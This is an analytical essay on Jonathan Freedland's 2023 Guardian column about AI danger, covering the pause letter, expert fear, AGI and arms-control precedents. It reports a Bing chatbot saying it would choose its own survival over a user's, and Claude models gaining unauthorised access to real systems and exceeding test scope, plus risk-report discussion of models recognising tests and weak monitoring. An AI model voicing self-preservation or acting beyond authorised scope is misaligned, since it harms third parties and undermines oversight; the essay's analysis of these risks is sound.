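# Jonathan Freedland's Guardian columns on the dangers of AI

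## Who Jonathan Freedland is and what prompted him to write about AI

Jonathan Freedland (born 1967) is a British journalist, broadcaster and novelist who writes a weekly politics column for the Guardian. In late May 2023 he devoted his column to artificial intelligence. Under a headline that began "The future of AI is chilling", he argued that the technology threatened civilisation but that people acting together, mostly through their governments, could still contain it. He has since written about Elon Musk, lies that spread online and the few people who control the technology that spreads them.

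Freedland has spent most of his career in political reporting and comment. He started at the short-lived Sunday Correspondent, joined the BBC as a news reporter in 1990, and became the Guardian's Washington correspondent in 1993. He returned to London in 1997 to write editorials and columns. From May 2014 until early 2016 he ran the paper's opinion section as executive editor, and he still writes its Saturday column. His prizes, including a special Orwell Prize in 2014, are for political journalism. He also presents The Long View, a BBC Radio 4 series that compares current events with episodes from the past, and since 2021 he has co-hosted the podcast Unholy with the Israeli news anchor Yonit Levi.

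He has also written nine thrillers, eight of them under the name Sam Bourne. One thriller, *To Kill the Truth* (2019), is relevant to his later columns about online lies. His biography of Rudolf Vrba, *The Escape Artist* (2022), reached number two on the Sunday Times bestseller list. Vrba took part in the first escape by Jews from Auschwitz and, in the words of the subtitle, "broke out of Auschwitz to warn the world". Freedland's AI column, published a year after the biography, is also about people who try to warn others.

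Freedland's career has not been technical, and he writes about AI as a political generalist. In *The chilling battle with AI*, the shortened version of his column printed in the Guardian Weekly, he counts himself among the "lay folk" whom AI scares. The column form also limits how much he can cover. In the reprint, he fits a chatbot transcript, several expert warnings, some historical precedents and a list of policies into about a thousand words.

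In a column like that, Freedland can report who is worried and what they have asked for, and explain an argument so that people outside the field can follow and question it. After three decades covering politics, he may also have a better sense than most engineers of what governments will do. But a column can't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Freedland ran no tests and compared no technical papers. In the reprint he quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects the worst, but no sceptics. His case rests on their testimony, so it matters a good deal whether he reports it correctly.

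### Existential risk and AGI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt, but a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might, even if it killed no one. Freedland uses the term more loosely. He writes, for instance, that chemical weapons pose an existential risk to humanity. This is hard to defend in the strict sense because, although chemical weapons have killed a great many people, it is difficult to see how they could kill everyone.

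Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Definitions vary in how capable a system must be. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", while *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, by the Time correspondent Perrigo (2023), describes AGI as surpassing human cognitive ability.

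Freedland also describes AGI as no longer relying on specific prompts from people and beginning to develop "its own goals, its own agency". A highly capable system would not necessarily have goals of its own. A machine could match the best scientists at every task and still do only what someone asks of it, while a far more limited program could pursue a single aim with great persistence. People in the field disagree about whether a system with general ability would also develop its own goals, and much of Freedland's fear depends on the answer.

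### February to June 2023

Freedland traces his unease to a chatbot transcript that he found chilling. He had come across it about three months before the column, probably in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The bot used technology from OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the previous November. A tech writer had asked the bot about itself and posted its replies, in which it demanded obedience, threatened to become angry and said that, if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it "would probably choose my own".

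Such text shows what a language model will produce when a user prods it, but it isn't evidence that whatever produced it wants to survive. Freedland partly concedes this when he suggests that the bot may have absorbed "a diet of B-movie science fiction". He writes that he also reminded himself that new technologies often alarm people at first, but he was still afraid.

In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, turned the alarm into a campaign with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter. The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later, when people shared it on social media before its planned release. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

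The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the letter became public, for at least six months. Outsiders had to be able to verify the pause, and governments were to impose one if the companies did not agree to it quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The signatories also asked for longer-term measures, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large concentrations of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems), ways to tell real content from synthetic, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Ordinary AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

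The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, published in Fortune on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute offered a definition two days later. Its staff wrote that the total computation in a training run is a fair proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

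Besides Bengio and Russell, the early signatories included Harari, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, at least four Google employees, and Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute. The number of signatories had passed 1,800 by 31 March and later reached 31,810.

Opposition came just as fast. Kahn quoted Andrew Ng, a pioneer of the branch of machine learning behind these models, who called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and said there was no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan both thought the letter fed the hype around AI, and were worried about harms already under way. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had expressed concern about it. None of this dissent appears in the reprint, where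 Freedland sums up informed opinion as "Those who know it best fear it most," which is true of only some experts.

It was certainly true of Hinton, whose research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples, underlies today's AI systems. Hinton had not signed the pause letter. On Monday 1 May he confirmed that he had resigned from Google the week before, and according to the Daily Times he said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers, not to criticise the company. Fortune (2023) quoted him telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought them "very close to it". He was a little more guarded in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, saying that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but soon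 might be. He also told the BBC that he was 75 and it was time to retire. Freedland reports the change of mind and the regret, but in the reprint he does not mention the retirement.

The Guardian published Freedland's column in late May, probably on Friday 26 May. That date fits his mention of a faked photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, which went viral on Monday 22 May. He could cite Hinton's departure and the pause letter as evidence that insiders were afraid, but the extinction statement had not yet appeared.

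On Tuesday 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The centre, a nonprofit, confirmed signatories by email or personal contact. They agreed only to a ranking of priorities, since the sentence included no request for a pause, a regulator or a law. That probably helped bring in executives who would not have accepted the demands made in March.

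Three days later, on 2 June, the Guardian Weekly ran a shortened version of the column. The original column preceded the extinction statement, though the reprint's date could easily make it look like a response. The reprint doesn't mention the statement, and the open letter Freedland cites is the one from March.

### Whether ChatGPT's makers signed the pause letter

Freedland describes the pause letter as the work of over a thousand "big players in the field", including Musk and "the people behind ChatGPT". The claim about ChatGPT is wrong, at least on any natural reading. Perrigo reported that no OpenAI employee had signed as of Tuesday 28 March, and that the name of Altman, the company's chief executive, had briefly appeared on the list. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said that Altman had not signed (Carrier Management, 2023). The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that people had added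 some names "incorrectly and maliciously" before the planned release.

Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) is an unofficial copy of the early list, reposted on a blog. None of its about 1,340 entries, some of them duplicates, gives OpenAI as an affiliation. The repost is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the reporting. "Big players" also seems an overstatement, because the list includes an electrician, a staff nurse and a retired teacher alongside the professors and chief executives. An OpenAI employee may have signed later, among the tens of thousands who did, but that would hardly justify the phrase "the people behind ChatGPT".

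The mistake may have arisen because Altman's name had been on the list for a few hours. Musk is a less likely source of the confusion. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was at first its largest donor, but he left its board in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and Freedland names him separately. The letter also quotes OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, to which the institute's staff replied, "We agree. That point is now." Someone reading quickly might take the quotation as a sign that the company supported the letter.

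The error matters somewhat because the sentence tells readers that the makers of the best-known AI product were themselves asking for a halt. OpenAI, whose model set the proposed ceiling, was not asking for one. Wong responded to the letter that OpenAI had already spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 after its training ended. Meyer (2023) explained in Fortune, in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that Altman had not signed the pause letter and had criticised it before he signed the extinction statement.

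If Freedland had written a week later, a narrower version of his claim would have been true. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Altman among its signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, its chief technology officer Mira Murati and the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. These were the people behind ChatGPT, and the statement they signed expresses the fear that Freedland describes, though it does not call for the pause he recommends.

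Some of their colleagues later moved closer to that position. In July 2026, staff from across the industry signed a letter that warned of AI development outrunning people's ability to understand or control it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, names OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Zaremba again among the signatories. They asked for the means to slow development, a weaker request than the immediate halt the institute had demanded in March 2023.

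## The argument that AI threatens civilisation

Freedland wrote a newspaper column and not a formal proof, but his argument of May 2023 breaks down fairly easily into four premises:

1. Revulsion at a chatbot proves nothing about whether AI is dangerous.
2. The people who know AI best fear it most.
3. AI may make a "category leap" to AGI, a general intelligence with its own goals.
4. Such a system could kill people, either as a weapon in human hands or because people obstructed its aims.

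Freedland concludes that AI threatens civilisation and that governments must act quickly. He gives no probabilities. His evidence that AGI may be near is that "plenty of experts" think so, and his examples of how it might kill people come from Hinton and Yudkowsky.

In a passage of the original column that the Guardian Weekly cut, Freedland rightly concedes that moral philosophers try to put aside revulsion, or "the yuck factor". He still opens with the frightening transcript and adds a ChatGPT haiku on world domination that ends "Human fate unsure". He also mentions that the Bing bot filled the screen with "I am. I am not." when someone asked whether it was sentient.

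Three Guardian readers replied to the column of 26 May in *The existential threat from AI* (Haines, Huxley and Hyde, 2023). Roger Haines compared worrying about whether an AI is sentient to worrying about whether a prosthetic limb is alive. His point doesn't weaken the rest of Freedland's case, because a system could do great harm without being sentient.

### What expert fear shows

Hinton is the only one of the three people Freedland quotes on the danger who has built the technology. Freedland calls Yudkowsky an "AI pioneer" and a leader in the field for two decades, but Yudkowsky made his name by arguing about future AI. In *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky's recent book, James Ball (2025) still credits him with being one of the first to take superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people) seriously, and with helping to introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their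 first funder. Most readers wouldn't take "AI pioneer" to mean someone who was early to worry about AI, as Yudkowsky was.

Hinton is a much better source. But Freedland chooses to quote his remark that it is sometimes "as if aliens had landed" and nobody has noticed because they speak good English. The remark shows how strange Hinton finds these systems, but it doesn't give a reason to think they are dangerous.

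Equally eminent people disagreed with Hinton. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, but he was not alarmed. In June 2023 Matt Clifford, who advised the British prime minister on AI, cited LeCun as a credible expert who thought that nobody knew how to build such powerful systems and that it could take decades. Andrew Brown complained in his Church Times column, *Press* (2023), that The Times had left this out when it reported Clifford as warning of mass deaths within two years. Andrew Ng, who had opposed the pause, used a letter to his readers that June, *Existential Risk?*, to ask for a conversation about "the realistic risks".

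A signature on the extinction statement can be hard to interpret. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Expert fear is still a good reason to investigate and take precautions, though it is a poor guide to the odds. If two of three engineers thought a bridge might fall, few people would drive across it on the word of the third. But engineers have seen many bridges stand and some collapse, while nobody has observed an AGI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

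Kenan Malik, a columnist for the Guardian's sister paper, the Observer, doubted that the fear was sincere. In *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, Malik (2023) asked why technology leaders who believed their products were so dangerous kept spending billions of dollars to build them. He compared them to an addict who pleads for enforced rehab, and suggested that talk of super-powerful products flattered their egos and helped their profits. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) pointed to the same inconsistency in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They wrote that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once. Both pieces respond to the extinction statement and neither mentions Freedland, but they bear directly on his use of insiders' testimony.

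The best reply to Malik came three years later, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his explanation that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

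Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes the same trap. Joe Benton had just left Anthropic and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He wrote that many safety researchers fear taking part in enormous harm if they stay, but expect less conscientious people to replace them if they leave. This dilemma can lead people to keep building AI even though it frightens them.

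The race doesn't excuse everyone equally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. He may well believe this, but it is also the view that best suits his company's commercial interests.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Benton, who used to work under Hubinger, vouches for his sincerity, saying that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. Hinton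 puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

These numbers are personal judgments rather than calculations from past cases, and they don't all describe the same event. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, around 2030, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036.

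Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, made nearly the same claim as Freedland about those who know AI best. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Marks as writing that, in general, the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they are. This testimony is useful, but it comes from a company that has long presented itself as the safety-minded one and has presumably attracted people who were already worried.

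In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball objected in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that commentators had assumed the people making the technology must know best, and had barely asked where their claims came from. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations no one else can understand, and that this framing needs challenging more than the percentages do. The linguist Emily Bender had made a related complaint in May, describing the companies' warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

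Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on the future of humanity, and Freedland relies on the assumption that it does. The suggestion that the industry imposed the story is less convincing. Ball himself traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and to Stephen Hawking, and neither man was selling AI products. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt". Marketing seems an unlikely motive for a man leaving the industry, and a claim can be true even if companies profit from it.

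The size of the reaction to Coxon's post does not show whether its warning is true. The post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 received 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres and partly to an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. He notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

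### The leap to AGI, and where goals come from

Freedland's "category leap" combines general ability with self-chosen goals, and each needs its own evidence.

Freedland's claim that GPT-4 finished in the top 10% of candidates on the US bar exam, a 2023 figure from OpenAI, needs correcting. Eric Martínez found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that the figure was based on a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Compared with first-time takers, he estimated, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays.

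In the original column Freedland also calls 55,000 planned redundancies at the telecoms company BT "surely a harbinger of things to come". That number was the top of a range that started at 40,000 and included contractors. BT attributed only about 10,000 of the cuts to AI and automation, and much of the rest to finishing its fibre network. This breakdown was in the news when Freedland wrote. He offers both figures as signs of harm already under way, so correcting them doesn't refute his claim about AGI. But both made AI look more formidable than it was.

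Malik thought in 2023 that AGI was a long way off. He described ChatGPT as supremely good at cutting and pasting text, with negligible understanding of the world, and borrowed the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a program that strings plausible words together without grasping them. He held to this view in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology* (March 2024), where he wrote that the problems AI poses are "not existential, but social". Lazar and colleagues were more cautious. They thought that most signatories of the extinction statement believed runaway AI would require a significant scientific advance that nobody could predict, and that more urgent harms should therefore come first.

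Events have gone against Malik on capability, because AI models now do work that can't be described as cutting and pasting text. By August 2026, Anthropic's models had outgrown its best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such automation. Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's list that includes the claim that Claude, Anthropic's model, "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, which Amodei treated as ordinary business.

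It also suggests how a leap might happen, which Freedland never explains. If AI systems can design better AI systems, each generation could speed up the next. Benton fears that progress would then go from fast to uncontrollable, though this is still a forecast.

Freedland expects AGI to stop relying on "specific prompts from humans". In a limited sense, this has already happened with the systems that developers call agents, which can run for days without anyone typing a prompt, although a person still sets the initial goal. The computer scientist Cal Newport explains that in these systems an ordinary program sends a language model a description of the goal and the current situation, and prompts it for the next step. The program carries out that step, updates its description of the situation and repeats the cycle.

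Several accidents in 2026 show how such a system can go wrong even when people have chosen its goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

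The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a worse result with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), testers asked the model to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These testers had enabled internet access on purpose. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

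According to the critic's list in Mowshowitz, Anthropic first told Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from the letter. Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach the internet, but not why it then went beyond its instructions. Still, the incidents described in these accounts can be explained without assuming that the model invented a goal of its own. The testers set a task, and the model pursued it by means they had not approved.

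Newport concludes that the danger comes from one narrow kind of agent, with hacking tools, few restrictions and long periods without supervision, and that companies could stop developing it. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Some evidence supports his view that the danger is narrow. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four, although most of those transcripts came from situations with far less opportunity for harm. But Newport also says that the companies are racing to give these agents more power and autonomy, which may widen the category.

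These cases also support Freedland's argument in a way he didn't anticipate. For people to become an obstacle to an AI, the AI must pursue a goal persistently and with few limits, but it doesn't need to have come up with the goal itself.

### Weapons and runaway systems

Freedland treats two different ways AI could kill people as degrees of the same danger. He quotes Hinton's warning that Putin would make "hyper-intelligent robots with the goal of killing Ukrainians". Those robots would be doing what their owner wanted. A few sentences later, after a passage on faked images and the threat to truth, he imagines an AI that kills people, against everyone's wishes, because they stand in the way of its goal. The difference matters for safety work because a perfectly obedient AI would never run out of control but would be an excellent weapon for a dictator.

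AI companies now usually treat the two separately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as three distinct threats.

Lazar and colleagues think people should worry more about misuse than about rogue AI. They argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to be able to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They seem right about the order of events, but the argument is weaker about priorities, because a danger that arrives second may be larger and take longer to prepare for. The objection also applies less to Freedland than to the extinction statement, since he puts Putin's robots first.

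Brown's Church Times column makes much the same case, that people should fear AIs "thoroughly controlled by malevolent actors" more than AIs out of control. Brown does not mention Freedland or reply to him, and the Guardian article Brown criticises is a review of an exhibition about nineteenth-century China.

Malik objects to treating the machine as an agent. His example is Randal Quran Reid, a Black man who spent six days in jail in Georgia because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a theft suspect in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Malik blames the people who built the software, those who trusted the match and those who obtained a warrant by attributing the match to "a credible source". He calls blaming the machine "moral outsourcing", a term he takes from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury. This is a fair correction to much writing about AI, but people can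 be responsible for a system without fully controlling it. People chose to give Mythos 5 internet access and remove its safeguards, and they are answerable for that, yet the model still did things they had not intended.

Freedland borrows an example from Yudkowsky of how an AI could kill by itself. It is meant to answer the objection that a program with no body can't hurt anyone. Laboratories make proteins to order from genetic sequences that customers email to them. On this account, an AI with only an internet connection could place an order, have people unknowingly make what it had designed, and eventually build artificial life forms that would act for it in the physical world.

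The example answers the objection in principle, because people carry out emailed instructions from strangers every day, but it is much less persuasive as a forecast. Freedland writes that the step from ordering proteins to building life forms would "surely not pose too steep a challenge", but he gives no argument for this, and a protein is not an organism. The AI would need either a design that worked the first time or a way to test it, as well as a supplier that didn't ask questions and people willing to handle the product.

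The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a similar reaction to a later scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI releases self-replicating machines that consume the surface of the earth. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson felt there must be "practical bottlenecks" that the story had not fully accounted for. Yudkowsky usually answers that a mind far beyond ours would find routes we can't foresee. He may be right, but the claim is very hard to test, and one of Aaronson's readers complained that every such scenario seems to depend on AI being indistinguishable from magic.

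Killing many people is also very different from killing everyone. In the interview that the Times misreported, Clifford spoke of threats that could kill "many humans, not all humans". Yudkowsky expects a too-powerful AI, built under present conditions, to end all biological life on Earth. Freedland quotes him as the most severe of the doomsayers but doesn't say whether he agrees. Freedland's headline describes only a threat to civilisation, which would require much less than the end of all life.

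How close present systems are to any of this is partly an empirical question, and Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July 2026, is one of the more detailed attempts to answer it. In it the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company having noticed. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour under test weaker evidence that they are aligned.

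In October, METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

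The review is limited because the evaluators worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The evaluators agreed that the risk was low, but that judgement depends mostly on limits on capability that Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove, so it offers little reassurance about later models.

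## The case for collective political action

Freedland follows his warnings with an argument against despair. He admits that it is easy to "succumb to a bleak fatalism", because technology "carries the swagger of inevitability". In the original column, though not in the reprint, he also concedes that a six-month moratorium would be harder than it seems, since governments might need the whole six months "just to organise a meeting". But he concludes that "we are still in charge of our fate", arguing that people have restrained dangerous technologies before and that governments can take practical steps.

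Other commentators in 2023 were less hopeful. A writer in the New Statesman (2023) saw "no chance of any pause", since commercial competition and geopolitical rivalry would push companies and armies to continue. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) gave Yudkowsky's call for a complete freeze about as much chance as the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal in 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The obstacle in both pieces is what economists call a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from acting together but each has a reason not to move first.

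Freedland's precedents can refute the sweeping fatalist claim that people always build whatever they can, because one real case of restraint is enough to disprove it. How much hope they offer for AI depends on how closely the case of AI resembles them.

### Cloning, chemical weapons and the bomb

Freedland's first precedent is human cloning, which he says ethics laws stopped "in its tracks". Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, became public knowledge in February 1997, and the Council of Europe opened a protocol against cloning human beings for signature on 12 January 1998. Britain never signed it but passed its own law, the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Parliament passed the Act within three weeks of a High Court ruling that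 existing law did not cover such embryos.

Coverage is patchy, though. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 ratifications of the cloning protocol, which came into force in 2001. The United States has no federal law on reproductive cloning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning*, although several states prohibit it. The United Nations debated a worldwide ban for four years but in 2005 adopted only a non-binding declaration.

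The laws did not stop the science either. In *Human reproductive cloning*, the Stanford law professor Greely (2020) recounts that researchers cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells in 2013, and that a Chinese team announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018. As far as Greely could tell, nobody had then tried to make a cloned baby, even though many countries had never banned it. He calls this "a real mystery". One possible reason is that scientists had found an easier way to make stem cells matched to a patient, which made cloned embryos much less medically interesting. Regulators sometimes had an effect. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped a religious group, the Raëlians, from pursuing human cloning in a West Virginia laboratory, but the group then moved its operation to the Bahamas. On the whole, cloning is an example of people not pursuing something that few of them wanted.

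Chemical weapons are a better precedent, because states had made and used them. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, 82 years after the first large gas attack of the First World War. As Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*, the convention bars its 193 members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using such weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. An international organisation in The Hague carries out routine inspections and can investigate alleged violations.

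The convention did not stop Syria, a member since 2013, from using chemical weapons. The other members suspended some of its rights, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes the consequences for Bashar al-Assad as minimal. Freedland allowed for this in the original column, where he wrote that chemical weapons are controlled "however imperfectly", but the reprint omits those two words. Chemical weapons were probably also easier to control because well-equipped armies had little need of gas, whereas they have a great deal of use for AI.

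Freedland takes his third precedent, nuclear weapons, from Harari and calls it "perhaps the most apt". In an Economist essay of 28 April 2023, Harari wrote that after 1945 people "reshaped the entire international order" to keep nuclear technology under control, and described AI as a new weapon of mass destruction. In his talk *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), which contains nearly the same passage, Harari adds that this weapon "can annihilate our mental and social world". He was worried about machines that manipulate people through language. Freedland had just discussed killer robots and artificial life forms, so his readers could easily take "weapon of mass destruction" to mean something that kills.

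### From 1945 to 1968

The reshaping that Harari describes took a long time, and the first attempt failed. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the US government, and then the Baruch Plan proposed that an international body control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

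Meanwhile, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that states weren't diverting it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and came into force in 1970. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the argument that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

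On that timetable, a treaty on AI would arrive in 2045, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. There may be less time than that because, as Harari notes, AI can produce more powerful versions of itself, unlike nuclear weapons.

The treaty also did less than "under control" suggests. It allowed five states to keep their weapons, and the American stockpile had reached about 31,000 warheads by 1967. A similar bargain over AI might keep the most dangerous systems away from some dictators. It would do much less about a runaway system, which would be dangerous whoever owned it because, unlike a bomb, it could cause harm without anyone deciding to use it.

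Inspections took longer still to work well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for checking compliance, but several in the weaker ones that came before. Inspectors had concentrated on sites that governments declared, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the rules. Progress can also go backwards. In February 2023, three months before Freedland's column, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals.

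### How far AI resembles them

| | Commercial value | Producers | Ease of detection | Agreement about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Small | A few specialist laboratories | Difficult before a birth | Broad on cloned babies, divided on research embryos |
| Chemical weapons | None for the weapons, large for the chemical industry | Potentially any state with a chemical industry | Fairly good, with inspections | Nearly universal |
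| Nuclear weapons | None for the weapons, large for nuclear power | A small number of states | Good at declared sites, harder at secret ones | Strong after Hiroshima |
| Advanced AI | Very large | A few companies at the frontier, many close behind | Possible for chips and data centres, hard for software | Disputed, even among experts |

AI compares badly in most of these respects, as critics of the nuclear analogy point out. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, software is hard to monitor, and no disaster like Hiroshima has united opinion.

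Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that a precedent can be useful without being a model to copy. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Equally drastic ideas about AI are also easier to discuss because serious people once proposed giving the bomb to an international body. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it helps Freedland less, because he presents the handling of the bomb as a success and the most useful lessons come from the years of failure.

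Commercial value may be less of an obstacle to restraining AI than it looks. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* describes three technologies, worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, that people declined to pursue or pursued slowly. It concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when combined with enforced regulation. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* contends that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something that already exists. If so, governments have a better chance of holding back AI systems that haven't been built than of withdrawing those already in use.

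In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas collects many more examples of restraint, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because nobody remembers weapons that were never built. But he also observes that some abandoned technologies had no prospect of making a profit until they were finished. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they build the next.

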